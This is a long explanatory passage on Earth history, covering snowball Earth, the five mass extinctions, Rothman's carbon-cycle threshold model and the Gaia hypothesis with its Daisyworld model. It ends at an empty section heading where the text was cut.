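Evidence that glaciers repeatedly advanced and retreated once seemed to favour open water. A planet sealed in ice should have had little snowfall, so it was hard to explain how its glaciers could keep changing. On the Garvellach Islands off Scotland, the tops of 13 separate layers of Sturtian glacial debris were exposed to cold, dry air before the ice returned. *Orbital forcing of ice sheets during snowball Earth* finds cycles in Sturtian iron deposits that match those of Earth's orbit. Later simulations weakened the argument for open water. In them, ice slowly turns to vapour at the equator and falls as snow elsewhere, and once carbon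 dioxide has built up, ice sheets on a fully frozen planet respond to changes in the orbit.

The Marinoan rocks in Namibia support the hard version. If the ice there had repeatedly advanced and retreated as it did in recent ice ages, it should have carved relief tens to hundreds of metres deep. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues traced over 400 contacts between layers in drone photographs and found a typical relief of only 6 metres, so the edge of the ice had hardly moved in 4 million years. Cryogenian glacial sediments also built up 3 to 10 times more slowly than those of later ice ages of similar length, which fits a planet with very little snow. The waterbelt is also fragile in models, where it depends on uncertain details of clouds and sea ice.

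Some of the ocean may have been free of ice during parts of the Sturtian. Thin annual layers in the Scottish rocks record climate swings lasting from years to centuries, including one that resembles El Niño. In models, complete ice cover suppresses most such swings, but they can return if about 15 per cent of the ocean is ice-free. The openings may have been brief. Salt also lowers the freezing point of seawater, and *The role of salinity in Snowball Earth* (2026) finds that including it shifts both the freezing and the thawing thresholds. On present evidence, the Marinoan looks like a hard snowball for most of its length, and the Sturtian could have been one interrupted by periods of open water.

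### Where life held out

Life needed liquid water, a source of energy and, for many organisms, oxygen. A strip of open sea would have supplied all three, but life could have survived without open sea. Dust would have collected on the ice near the equator as the ice turned to vapour and left it behind. Dark patches of dust absorb sunlight and melt the ice into pools called *cryoconite holes*, which exist on glaciers today and suit cyanobacteria and some more complex, single-celled organisms. Ice-free valleys offered another refuge. In 1971 researchers found cyanobacteria living in rock crevices 2,000 metres up in Antarctica's mountains, less than 360 kilometres from the South Pole.

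Some organisms also lived in the sea. *Mid-latitudinal habitable environment for marine eukaryotes* uses iron and nitrogen in fossil-bearing rocks as evidence that complex-celled life lived at middle latitudes late in the Marinoan, so the refuges were not all at the equator. But the Marinoan was the shorter glaciation and was already waning by then, so this evidence reveals little about the worst of the Sturtian.

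Animals are the most surprising possible survivors. Some researchers attribute fossil molecules from Oman to sponges, and the molecules date from no later than the interval between the two glaciations. If these researchers are right, animals survived the whole Marinoan. Tasistro-Hart and colleagues suggest that the Marinoan's short length may have saved them, because 4 million years under ice would have used up less of the sea's oxygen than the Sturtian's 56 million years did. Minsky and colleagues think warm intervals kept oxygen from collapsing during the Sturtian as well.

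Nobody knows how many lineages died. Cryogenian fossils are rare and show little variety, so there is no good list of species from before the ice to compare with one from after it. The survivors had to last in small refuges for millions of years, until enough carbon dioxide built up to melt the ice.

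## How completely, and how fast, did life recover from mass extinctions?

The fossil record improves greatly from about 540 million years ago, when many sea animals evolved shells and skeletons. The five largest extinctions since then are the best evidence of what comes back after a catastrophe and how long recovery takes.

### How to count extinct species

Palaeontologists record the lowest and highest rock layers in which each kind of animal appears. They count a kind as lost if it appears below a boundary but never above it. They usually count genera, groups of closely related species, because a genus leaves more fossils than any one of its species. Then they estimate how many species must have died out to remove that many genera.

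A genus survives if any of its species does, so a mass extinction usually removes a larger share of species than of genera. Suppose every genus has four species, and each species has an 85 per cent chance of dying out, independently of the others. The chance that a whole genus dies out is then 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. Under these assumptions, a 52 per cent loss of genera in the fossil record would imply an 85 per cent loss of species. But a catastrophe often kills related species together, because they live in similar places and have similar weaknesses. In the extreme case, where all the species in a genus survive or die out together, the same loss of genera would imply a species loss of only 52 per cent.

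This is one reason estimates for the end-Permian extinction differ. In 1979 David Raup calculated that it might have killed as many as 96 per cent of marine species. In 2016 Steven Stanley allowed for the clustering of deaths and arrived at 81 per cent. He also pointed out that the higher figures combined the end-Permian extinction with a separate one about 10 million years earlier.

The timing of an extinction is also hard to determine. The last known fossil of a rare species is usually older than its last living member, so a sudden extinction can look gradual. A gap in the rocks can make a gradual extinction look sudden. The number of species can also fall because fewer new ones appear, even if species die out no faster than usual. *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (Rothman, 2017) cites two research groups who think this happened in the Late Devonian.

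The species losses in this table are the widely used figures that Anthony Barnosky and colleagues compiled in 2011. The table also includes Stanley's lower estimate for the end-Permian.

| Extinction | Date | Marine species lost | Leading cause | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 445 Ma | 86% | Ice age and loss of oxygen in the sea | 5 million years in ancient North America, perhaps 20 million worldwide |
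| Late Devonian | 372 Ma | 75% | Loss of oxygen in the sea | Over 100 million years for large coral reefs |
| End-Permian | 252 Ma | 81–96% | Eruptions in Siberia | 5 to 10 million years for many communities |
| End-Triassic | 201 Ma | 80% | Eruptions as the Atlantic began to open | Several million years, longer for reefs |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 Ma | 76% | Asteroid strike | About 10 million years for plankton species |

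The recovery times are rough and measure different things, so they don't show which extinction was hardest to recover from. The Devonian loss covers several pulses of extinction over millions of years. The causes of the two oldest events are the least certain, but Gandhi, Lockwood and colleagues (2026) note in *Modeling the response of the marine carbon cycle to extreme CO2 injection* that recent work links both to large eruptions as well.

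### From Siberian magma to a suffocating sea

The end-Permian extinction began with the Siberian Traps, a region where a few million cubic kilometres of magma rose through the crust. Gandhi and colleagues divide the activity into three phases lasting about 900,000 years in total. For the first 330,000 years, lava erupted in separate pulses. For the next 420,000 years, most of the magma spread underground. Further eruptions followed for about 150,000 years.

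The underground phase may have done the most harm. The magma heated sediments rich in organic matter, which released carbon dioxide, sulfur dioxide and other gases on top of those from the magma itself. In 2017, Seth Burgess and coworkers dated the start of the extinction to near the start of this phase.

Limestone records the release of carbon. Organic matter contains relatively little carbon-13, the heavier of carbon's two stable isotopes. When carbon from organic matter enters the sea, the share of carbon-13 in new limestone falls. At Meishan in southern China, the main fall took about 60,000 years, although estimates for the whole disturbance range from 50,000 to 500,000 years. *Six-fold increase of atmospheric pCO2 during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* reports the accompanying rise in carbon dioxide. Oxygen isotopes in the tooth-like fossils of small, eel-shaped animals suggest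 that tropical seas warmed by about 8 to 10°C.

Warm water holds less oxygen, but most sea animals need more oxygen as they warm. Justin Penn and coworkers calculated in 2018 that this mismatch alone could explain more than half of the marine losses. Warming also slows the mixing that carries oxygen into the deep sea, and decaying plankton use up more of it, as in the 2025 overshoot model. Some microbes in oxygen-poor water produce poisonous hydrogen sulfide, which is part of Peter Ward's argument that life itself caused most mass extinctions.

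Carbon dioxide also made the sea more acidic and used up the carbonate ions (CO₃²⁻) from which animals build shells:

$$\mathrm{CO_2 + CO_3^{2-} + H_2O \rightarrow 2\,HCO_3^-}$$

Corals and other animals with heavy carbonate skeletons suffered especially badly, as one would expect if acidification contributed. But heat, lack of oxygen and acidity all came from the same release of carbon and struck together, so it is hard to tell how many deaths each caused.

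Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Triassic super-greenhouse climate driven by vegetation collapse*, put the losses at 81 to 94 per cent of marine invertebrate species and 89 per cent of four-limbed land animal genera. *Six-fold increase* puts the loss of land vertebrate species at about 70 per cent. Extinctions usually remove a larger share of species than of genera, so the two land figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the lost genera contained very few species.

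### Why did the heat last five million years?

Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the climate should have cooled within about 100,000 years of each volcanic pulse. Even weathering at the slower rate described earlier should have removed over 90 per cent of the excess carbon dioxide within a million years. Instead, extreme heat lasted for about five million years. Some later eruptions may have added to the heat, but Xu and colleagues argue that it lasted mainly because the forests were lost.

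Plant fossils show that before the extinction, forests up to 50 metres tall covered many lowlands. Afterwards, most plants at low and middle latitudes were between 5 centimetres and 2 metres high. About 86 per cent of plant species disappeared there, compared with 66 per cent nearer the poles. Coal, which forms from buried peat, is missing from the rocks of the next several million years.

The researchers estimated plant growth by matching each ancient flora to a similar living one. By this estimate, land plants fixed 54 to 63 billion tonnes of carbon a year before the extinction and only 13 to 20 billion just after it, a fall of about 70 per cent. Annual uptake rose to between 25 and 32 billion tonnes in the next stage of the Triassic and returned to its pre-extinction level only after about 247 million years ago.

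Forests cool the planet by storing carbon in peat and by helping to break down rock, which speeds up weathering. Losing them lowers *k* in the weathering equation. Suppose *k* fell by half. If weathering speeds up by 15 per cent for each degree of warming, as in the 1981 model, the planet would have to warm by about 5°C before weathering matched the volcanic supply of carbon dioxide again. The thermostat would still work, but it would hold the planet at a higher temperature for as long as the forests were missing.

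Xu and colleagues tested the idea in a computer model of climate and the carbon cycle. When the model included the Siberian eruptions but no loss of vegetation, carbon dioxide rose from about 1,500 to 3,000 ppm, the equator warmed by about 2°C, and temperatures fell as soon as the eruptions stopped. When it also included the loss of vegetation, carbon dioxide settled at around 7,000 ppm. Surface temperatures at the equator reached 33 to 34°C and stayed high for about five million years, which agrees with the geological evidence. Slower weathering contributed more to this than the loss of peat did.

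The carbon dioxide levels are probably too high, because the climate model responds weakly to the gas. The result also depends on how much plants speed up weathering. The researchers assumed a fourfold difference between the least and most productive places, while other models use up to sevenfold.

A more basic limitation is that the plant maps were an input to the model, which did not calculate whether heat kept the forests from regrowing. The length of the simulated hot period therefore depends on how long forests are missing from the fossil record. The simulations support one half of the proposed positive feedback, that forest loss led to heat. The other half, that heat led to forest loss, is plausible because the fossils show the worst losses in the hottest regions.

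Some palaeontologists doubt that the forests disappeared worldwide. *Severest crisis overlooked* (2016) places the worst disruption on land after the marine extinction. Fossil plants could also be rare because conditions for preserving them were poor. Xu and colleagues answer that river and delta sediments kept forming across many regions, but without the coal that used to accompany them. Separate evidence comes from *Permo–Triassic boundary carbon and mercury cycling linked to terrestrial ecosystem collapse* (Dal Corso, Mills and colleagues, 2020), which found that a sudden, massive breakdown of plant matter on land best explains a spike in mercury at the time of the marine extinction.

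Two other proposals explain the long heat without relying on plants. Erosion may have exposed too little fresh rock for weathering to work well, or clay forming in the sea may have taken up dissolved minerals, so that less carbonate formed. Xu and colleagues accept that either could have contributed, but see no clear reason why either would have lasted five million years and then stopped.

The period was also unstable. Carbon isotope ratios swung repeatedly, and parts of the ocean lost their oxygen again and again. In *Earth system instability amplified biogeochemical oscillations following the end-Permian mass extinction*, Li, Lenton and colleagues (2025) attribute the swings to an oscillation between phosphorus in the sea and carbon in the air and ocean. Animals that recovered in a good spell could face another crisis soon afterwards.

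### An asteroid, and a warming with few extinctions

The end-Cretaceous extinction had an external cause and did not require a runaway in the carbon cycle. An asteroid about 10 kilometres across hit what is now Mexico, and dust, soot and sulfur droplets blocked sunlight. Photosynthesis largely stopped, so animals starved on land and in the sea. Large eruptions in India at about the same time may have made conditions worse.

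The carbon cycle shows a much smaller disturbance than at the end of the Permian, with a carbon isotope shift about a fifth as large in Rothman's compilation. The duration of the shift is uncertain, with estimates of 8,500 and 44,000 years from two deep-sea drill sites.

The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum came about 10 million years later. Carbon poured into the air and sea, the planet warmed by roughly 5 to 6°C, and the sea became more acidic. The climate then cooled again over about 200,000 years, at about the speed expected from weathering. Sea-floor sediments from this event provide some of the evidence for the weathering thermostat.

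Perhaps a third to a half of the foraminifera species living on the deep-sea floor died out, but other groups of microfossils show little or no extinction. On land, early primates and hoofed mammals spread to new continents. The climate recovered fairly fully after the warming, and survival among existing groups was high, a combination not seen in any of the five large extinctions.

The comparison is evidence against any simple temperature limit. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* (2021) proposes that mass extinctions occur when temperatures change by more than 5.2°C. The Paleocene-Eocene warming was around that size. But the study defines its threshold over timescales of a million years, which are too coarse to show such a short event clearly, and it cautions that fossil data underestimate the fastest rates of change.

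### Is there a speed limit for carbon?

Rothman looked for a rule that would separate deadly disturbances of the carbon cycle from harmless ones. He compiled 31 events from the past 542 million years, and calculated from the carbon isotopes how much the sea's store of dissolved carbon had changed in each. Let *M* be that change as a fraction of the normal store, and let τ be how long it took. He proposed that mass extinction follows when

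$$M > r_c\,\tau \quad \text{(slow events)} \qquad\qquad M > M_c \quad \text{(fast events)}$$

If carbon is added slowly enough for the sea to remove some of it during the event, both the rate and the amount matter. In a faster event, only the amount matters.

To set the critical rate *r*<sub>c</sub>, Rothman considered how quickly the carbon cycle could disturb itself. About 23 per cent of the carbon that enters the sea normally leaves it as buried organic matter. If microbes turned all of this into carbon dioxide instead, dissolved carbon would build up at that rate. Anything faster would need an unusual source, such as a volcano. The normal supply takes about 140,000 years to replace all the carbon in the sea, and Rothman assumed that the extra flow grows steadily from zero, so that on average it is half its peak. This gives

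$$r_c = \frac{0.23}{2 \times 140{,}000} \approx 8.2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per year}$$

He put the dividing line between fast and slow events at 10,000 years, roughly the time the modern sea takes to respond to a change in acidity. Multiplying the critical rate by that time gives *M*<sub>c</sub> = 0.0082, as a fraction of the carbon in the sea. The sea contains about 38,000 billion tonnes, so the critical amount for a fast event is about 310 billion tonnes. For an event lasting 100,000 years, it would be ten times as much.

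By 2017, human activity had added about 155 billion tonnes of carbon to the sea. Rothman compared the threshold with four projections for 2100, which ranged from just below to 74 per cent above it. He assumed, rather than calculated, a margin of error for the threshold of 50 per cent either way.

The rule separates mass extinctions from other past events only moderately well. The end-Permian flow peaked at almost five times the critical level, and the end-Ordovician, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous flows peaked at around twice that level, but the Late Devonian event was far below it. Only four of the eight events clearly above the critical level were mass extinctions, and the other four included the Paleocene-Eocene warming.

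Rothman suggests that the carbon in the harmless cases may have come from methane. Methane contains less carbon-13 than other organic carbon, so a smaller amount would explain the same isotope shift. The estimates would then fall by more than half, putting all four events below the line. But a similar correction would bring three of the mass extinctions down to about the line, so the explanation works only if the source of the carbon differed between the two groups.

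The isotopes may also record an effect of extinction rather than its cause. When plankton die, less organic carbon sinks, and the proportion of carbon-13 in surface water falls. This is a serious possibility for the end-Cretaceous extinction, where the asteroid is the obvious cause. The dates are poor for three of the five extinctions, although Rothman found the same overall trends after removing the badly dated events. No event in the collection lasted less than about 18,000 years, so the threshold for a release over a century or two is extrapolated from much slower changes.

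### A carbon cycle that fires like a nerve

About half the events in Rothman's collection had roughly the same maximum rate of change, whatever their cause. *Characteristic disruptions of an excitable carbon cycle* (Rothman, 2019) suggests that this is because the carbon cycle is *excitable*. An excitable system behaves like a nerve cell, which ignores a weak stimulus but fires a full signal when the stimulus passes a threshold, and then returns to rest.

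In the model, the positive feedback involves plankton shells. Carbon dioxide reduces the carbonate ions in seawater, so plankton make fewer or thinner shells. These shells act as ballast that carries dead organic matter into the deep sea. With less ballast, more of this matter decays near the surface and releases its carbon there, which reduces carbonate further.

One of the model's two equations tracks dissolved carbon. With the standard values, as Gandhi and colleagues set them out, it is

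$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 1 + \nu - \frac{4c^4}{c^4 + 1} + \frac{5 \times 0.5^4}{c^4 + 0.5^4} - w$$

Here *w* is the extra dissolved carbon and *c* is the amount of carbonate, both in the model's own units. Time, *t*, is in units of 10,000 years. The 1 is the normal supply of carbon and ν is the injection. The first fraction is burial, the second is the return of carbon near the surface, and the final −*w* represents mixing and exchange with the air, which bring the carbon back to its normal level.

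At rest, *c* is about 0.76 and the return term is 0.79. If carbonate falls to 0.4, the return term rises to about 3.5, so the sea gains carbon much faster than the injection alone would supply it. But burial also falls, from 1 to 0.1. Rivers continue to deliver the dissolved minerals that neutralise acid, and with so little burial these minerals accumulate and eventually restore the carbonate, and the surge ends.

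According to MIT News' *Breaching a “carbon threshold” could lead to mass extinction*, the modern sea would return to its steady state after tens of thousands of years. The model therefore has no second stable state in which the sea could remain, as a planet can remain frozen or a boat capsized. The runaway carries the sea far from its usual state and then back to it, but the return would be too slow to save animals that died during the surge.

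The size and length of a surge depend mostly on the sea rather than on the injection that started it. To start a surge, an injection must exceed a threshold rate, which is constant for injections lasting more than about 10,000 years and rises in inverse proportion to duration for shorter ones. An injection lasting 1,000 years must be ten times as fast as one lasting 10,000, so the total amount is the same.

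The model does not fully support the headline about mass extinction. The model's typical carbon surge matches the less harmful events in the record, and Rothman concludes that the surges that accompanied mass extinctions needed more carbon from outside, for example from massive volcanism. So crossing the threshold would be dangerous but would not by itself cause a mass extinction.

Gandhi and colleagues used the same model to show that the timing of carbon release matters as well as the total amount. They injected an average of 100,000 billion tonnes of carbon over a million years in random pulses, varying the average pulse size. In their examples, pulses of about 100 billion tonnes produced two large surges and pulses of 10,000 billion tonnes produced nine. Pulses of 1,000 billion tonnes produced 19, because they were often large enough to set off a surge and frequent enough to arrive before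 the sea had recovered.

They also compared the Siberian eruptions with the Columbia River eruptions, which covered part of the north-western United States with about 200,000 cubic kilometres of lava around 16 million years ago and caused no major extinction. They suggest that the Columbia River eruptions released less carbon and that the sea was less excitable in the cooler climate of that time. But they could not relate the model's measure of excitability to actual ocean temperatures, so this explanation is possible but untested.

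The model also covers only the chemistry of the upper ocean. On its own it cannot explain the five million hot years after the end-Permian extinction, because its surges fade much sooner. Something else, such as the loss of forests, must have changed the state the system was returning to. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* (2026) makes the related proposal that the damage depends on shifts between long-lasting states of the climate and carbon cycle as well as on the size of the disturbance.

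### Working ecosystems return before the species count does

After the end-Cretaceous extinction, some aspects of marine life recovered much faster than others. In 2018 Christopher Lowery and colleagues reported that life had returned to the asteroid's crater within years, and that a productive community lived there within 30,000 years. In 2019 Sarah Alvarez and colleagues, who studied fossil plankton, found that the ocean's communities remained unstable for 1.8 million years. Stability returned at about the time the ocean regained its full ability to carry carbon from the surface to the deep. The number of plankton species stayed low for millions of years longer.

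In *Delayed biological recovery from extinctions throughout the fossil record* (2000), James Kirchner and Anne Weil compared the rates at which marine genera and families died out with the rates at which new ones appeared. The appearance of new groups peaked about 10 million years after extinctions did. The delay remained when they left out the five largest extinctions, so it did not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Kirchner and Weil inferred a limit to how quickly evolution can replace lost groups. Recovery may start slowly because many species depend on opportunities that other species create, as reef fish depend on reefs.

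Missing fossils could produce part of this delay. If the first members of a new group are rare, palaeontologists may find only members that lived millions of years later. Peter Lu, Motohiro Yogo and Charles Marshall found in 2006 that the delay largely disappeared when they corrected for gaps in the record. In 2008 John Alroy used a larger database and also found that high extinction led new genera to evolve rapidly in the next interval, and that few of the surviving genera then died out.

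But even a recovery that starts promptly can take a long time to finish. Alroy estimated that a full rebound from the extinctions now under way would take at least 10 million years, and perhaps 40 million if they became as severe as those at the end of the Permian. The fossil databases used for such estimates divide time into intervals of about 10 million years, which are too long to show exactly when the rebound begins.

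After the end-Permian extinction, a hostile environment and damaged food webs may both have slowed recovery. *Delayed recovery of non-marine tetrapods after the end-Permian mass extinction* reports that four-limbed land animals, like many marine groups, recovered only in the Middle Triassic. Repeated warming could explain this delay, but some models produce a similar one from the structure of the ecosystem alone. With few species left, the loss of one can remove the only food of another, and populations boom and crash. These crashes could have caused some of the swings in the carbon cycle that geologists have taken as signs of outside disturbance.

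### Different groups took over

The species that spread first after the end-Permian extinction often tolerated bad conditions. On land, they included small, non-woody relatives of today's quillworts. *CAM photosynthesis may have conferred an advantage during the Permian–Triassic mass extinction* (2026) proposes that these plants took in carbon dioxide at night, as some quillworts and many desert plants do now. This would have let them keep their pores closed in the heat of the day. They dominated Early Triassic vegetation before trees became common again.

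By the Middle Triassic, forests grew about as much as they had before the extinction, but with different plants. Reefs returned too, but the old reef-building corals had died out and the ancestors of modern corals replaced them. On the sea floor, clams and their relatives became more common than brachiopods, the shellfish that had dominated for much of the previous 200 million years. On land, the reptile group that includes crocodiles and dinosaurs became dominant. Dinosaurs spread most widely after the end-Triassic extinction removed many of their competitors.

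Surviving a mass extinction did not guarantee a group's future. David Jablonski showed in 2002 that some marine groups came through one of the five mass extinctions and then dwindled or disappeared within a few million years. Ammonoids, squid relatives that had coiled shells, nearly died out at the end of the Permian, diversified again within a couple of million years, and nearly died out a second time at the end of the Triassic. They recovered, but disappeared at the end of the Cretaceous or very soon afterwards.

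Even the groups that gained most from a mass extinction could suffer heavy losses first. Mammals took over many of the roles that dinosaurs had filled, but most mammal species alive at the time of the asteroid strike did not survive it. Nicholas Longrich and coworkers estimated in 2016 that about 93 per cent of mammal species in western North America died out.

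## Can natural selection produce a planet that regulates itself?

Life survived every event described so far, but it did not cause all the recoveries. Volcanoes would have thawed the snowball Earth even if the planet had been lifeless. In the Gaia hypothesis, life plays a larger part in keeping the planet habitable. Evolutionary biologists soon objected that natural selection could not build a planet that regulates itself, and supporters have spent more than forty years looking for a process that could.

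### From the air of Mars to Gaia

In the 1960s the British chemist James Lovelock worked with NASA on ways to detect life on Mars. He and Dian Hitchcock proposed studying the planet's air from a distance. On a dead planet, gases react with one another until they are close to chemical equilibrium, where the mixture changes little. Living things keep releasing gases that react, so a mixture of gases that should have reacted away long ago is a sign of life.

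The atmospheres of Mars and Venus are close to chemical equilibrium, but Earth's is far from it. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) estimated that Earth's air contains about 10²⁹ times as much methane as it would at equilibrium. Methane lasts only about seven years in the air, so something must constantly replace it. They also estimated the atmosphere of a lifeless Earth by interpolating between Venus and Mars. That atmosphere had 300 millibars of carbon dioxide and 0.3 of oxygen, whereas the real one had 0.3 of carbon dioxide and 210 of oxygen.

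These figures show that life has transformed the air. Lovelock and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis drew a bolder conclusion, that life took control of its environment soon after it began. They wrote that conditions over most of the surface had never departed from those most favourable for life, and that the oceans had never frozen. Good evidence for snowball glaciations came later. They also looked for a purpose for each gas. Making methane takes up to 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures, and they thought life would not use so much energy for nothing. They suggested that methane's function was to carry hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where it could escape to space and so help maintain oxygen levels. A simpler explanation is that microbes make methane because the reaction gives them energy.

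People use the name Gaia for claims of very different strength. The weakest, which New World Encyclopedia's *Gaia theory* lists as "influential Gaia", is that life affects the planet. The rise of oxygen is enough to show this. A stronger claim is that life's effects include negative feedbacks that keep the climate or ocean chemistry steady. A still stronger one is that life keeps the planet fit for life, since steady conditions could still be bad ones. Some versions add that the feedbacks exist *because* they help life, much as hearts exist because pumping blood helps animals.

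Lovelock later softened the wording. Lovelock (1989) described regulation at a state merely "tolerable" for life and admitted that the early papers were "sometimes poetic". Lovelock (2003), in *The living Earth*, described a habitable state "for whatever is the current biota". Taken literally, this means that conditions stay habitable for the organisms already alive, and the microbes that oxygen drove from the sea surface are a counterexample. The phrase could also mean only that living things can survive in their current conditions, but that would be true of any inhabited planet.

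### A planet of black and white daisies

Early critics thought that planetary regulation would require foresight. Lovelock invented an imaginary planet to show that it does not, according to *Daisyworld* (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, 2008). Watson and Lovelock worked out the mathematics in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (1983). The planet has no clouds and almost no greenhouse effect, and only two kinds of daisy grow there. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75.

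How fast a daisy grows depends only on the temperature *T*<sub>d</sub> where it stands:

$$\beta = 1 - 0.003265\,(22.5 - T_d)^2$$

Growth is fastest at 22.5°C and stops at 5°C and 40°C. If one kind of daisy covers a share *a* of the planet and the share of bare ground is *x*, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a\,(x\beta - 0.3)$$

where 0.3 is the death rate. New daisies need bare ground, so growth slows as the planet fills up.

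The planet's temperature *T* comes from the same balance of absorbed and radiated heat as in the snowball calculation:

$$917\,L\,(1 - A) = \sigma\,(T + 273)^4$$

*A* is the planet's average albedo, and *L* is the brightness of its sun relative to a standard value, which delivers 917 watts per square metre. Finally, dark patches are warmer than the average and light patches cooler:

$$T_d = T + 20\,(A - A_d)$$

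where *A*<sub>d</sub> is the daisy's own albedo.

At *L* = 0.943, each kind covers 34 per cent of the planet and the average temperature is 22.5°C. The black daisies are at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, so both are 5 degrees from their best temperature and grow equally fast. Now let the sun brighten by 6 per cent, to *L* = 1:

1. Before the daisies respond, the planet warms to 26.9°C.
2. The black daisies are now at 31.9°C, much too warm for them, and their β falls from 0.92 to 0.71. The white daisies are at 21.9°C, almost ideal, and their β rises to nearly 1.
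3. About 33 per cent of the ground is bare. Black daisies therefore grow at a rate of 0.23 and die at 0.3, so they decline. White daisies grow at 0.33 and die at 0.3, so they spread.
4. The whiter planet reflects more sunlight and cools. It settles with 40 per cent white daisies and 27 per cent black ones, at 21.8°C.

The planet ends up slightly cooler than before the sun brightened. Black and white daisies share the same bare ground and have the same death rate, so they can coexist only while they grow equally fast. This keeps the black daisies at 27.5°C and the white ones at 17.5°C, however bright the sun is. As white daisies cover more of the planet, its average temperature must move closer to 17.5°C.

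### Steady, then suddenly dead

Solving the equations with Watson and Lovelock's values gives these temperatures as the sun slowly brightens:

| Brightness *L* | With daisies | Without life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −9°C | −9°C |
| 0.8 | 25°C | 11°C |
| 1.0 | 22°C | 27°C |
| 1.2 | 20°C | 41°C |
| 1.5 | 25°C | 59°C |
| 1.6 | 64°C | 64°C |

At about *L* = 0.72, black daisies take hold and quickly warm the planet from about 3°C to 24°C. This is also a runaway, since black daisies warm the planet and the warmth helps more of them grow. Black and white daisies then coexist from about 0.74 to 1.36. Over that range the planet cools from 26 to 19°C, while a lifeless one would warm from 5 to 51°C.

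Beyond a brightness of 1.36, only white daisies are left. They can no longer increase their share much, so the planet starts to warm. At around 1.48, the white daisies become warmer than is best for their growth, and the feedback changes sign. Extra heat now kills some of them, exposing darker ground that absorbs more heat. At about 1.56, the gain of this feedback reaches 1, all the daisies die, and the temperature jumps from 31 to 62°C. On a lifeless planet, the final 0.01 increase in brightness would have caused about half a degree of warming.

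Daisyworld also has hysteresis. White daisies cannot return until *L* falls below about 1.22, because the bare planet is too hot for them to start. On a round planet the collapse would be less abrupt, since some daisies would survive near the poles after the tropics became too hot. The regulated temperature gives little indication of how close the collapse is. At *L* = 1.5 the planet is at 25°C, the same as at *L* = 0.8, yet 4 per cent more sunlight would sterilise it.

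### Which assumption does the work?

Watson and Lovelock attribute the regulation to the peaked growth curve. Whether life warms or cools the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a range where more life slows further growth, and the system can settle there. They tested this with a version of the model in which white clouds form in the warm air rising above black daisies, so that the black daisies cool the planet. The white daisies die out, but the black daisies still hold the temperature fairly steady.

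The daisies steady the planet's temperature, but not at the 22.5°C at which they grow best. If more daisies make the planet colder, the stable temperature must be below 22.5°C, because cooling slows their growth only in that range. The peaked growth curve is therefore better evidence that life can steady its surroundings than that it makes them ideal.

The curve also stays in the same place. Watson and Lovelock point out that every organism has some best temperature, but evolution can change it. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that this can help, because daisies that adapt to prevailing conditions or tolerate extremes can persist under a wider range of sunlight. In other models, adaptation does harm. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) reviews the Flask model, a simulation of microbes with varied genes in a container of liquid. When the microbes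 could adapt to any conditions and shared no preference, "rebel" organisms sometimes appeared that grew quickly on an unused resource and pushed the environment away from what everything else needed. Populations crashed, and in extreme cases everything died. Regulation could emerge when all the microbes shared one fixed preference.

Daisyworld also conveniently assumes that, when the planet is cold, being black both helps the individual daisy and helps to warm the planet. Lenton and colleagues call this a special case and add that the model gives no reason why a planet should acquire such organisms. W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist and one of Gaia's first critics, regards the regulation as "baked in". Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, reply that Watson and Lovelock offered Daisyworld only as a parable, to show that regulation without foresight was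 possible. It does show that, but whether evolution would tend to produce such regulation is a separate question.

### Planets do not have offspring

Doolittle recalls that Lovelock's first book on Gaia, published in 1979, "both delighted and infuriated me", and that the *New York Review of Books* turned down his review of it. Although the review attacked her theory, Margulis helped to get it published in 1981 in the magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*, where she and Lovelock replied. Clarke and Dutreuil, in *1981* (2022), count the review among the first attacks on Gaia in print.

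Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave different numbers of offspring. Hearts improved because animals with better hearts left more young. Earth doesn't reproduce or belong to a population of planets that do. Doolittle accepted that some of Lovelock's feedback loops were real, but doubted that natural selection had made them or that they were "anything but accidental", as quoted in *Planetary cybernetics timeline*. In 1982 Richard Dawkins added that selection among planets would require a universe full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, with a few successes among them. The successful planets would also have to spawn copies of their life on new ones.

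Selection within a planet can also work against regulation. Suppose some plankton release a gas that steadies the climate, and making it leaves them with 1 per cent fewer offspring. Their neighbours benefit from the same climate without this loss. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, only about 1 in 23,000 of the plankton will still make the gas after 1,000 generations.

The 1974 paper contains an example of a worse problem. Lovelock and Margulis thought that ammonia from living things might have kept the young Earth warm. They noted that if a microbe had evolved to consume ammonia vigorously, the planet could have cooled catastrophically and irreversibly. They inferred that life must have had some way of sensing and opposing such a danger. But natural selection does not provide one, because the microbe would have multiplied as long as it had food. The cold would have come too late, and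 harmed too many other species as well, to put the microbe at a disadvantage.

The objection is strongest against the idea that regulation exists because it benefits life. Regulation could still have arisen by accident, but that would require explaining why it arose and why it has lasted.

### What ordinary selection can build

Ordinary selection can produce parts of a regulating system when the organisms that contribute to it also benefit. Some microbes take nitrogen from the air, which gives them an advantage when usable nitrogen is scarce in the sea. Some of this nitrogen leaks out to other organisms. When usable nitrogen is plentiful, the effort no longer gives the microbes an advantage, and rivals outcompete them. This keeps the level of nitrogen within limits, as happens with temperature on Daisyworld.

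Recycling can arise in a similar way. In the Flask model, one microbe's waste is another's food, so a mutant spreads if it can use that waste. Once these exchanges form a loop, every microbe in it grows faster than it could on the small outside supply alone.

Lenton and colleagues also describe a version with many flasks and some mixing between neighbours. Communities that improved their own flask grew denser and sent out more migrants, so they spread at the expense of communities that degraded theirs. This is close to Darwinian selection between whole ecosystems. It works only for conditions that differ from place to place and change quickly enough to affect the organisms responsible. Carbon dioxide and oxygen meet neither requirement, because they mix through the whole atmosphere and persist for a long time.

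### Selection that needs no offspring

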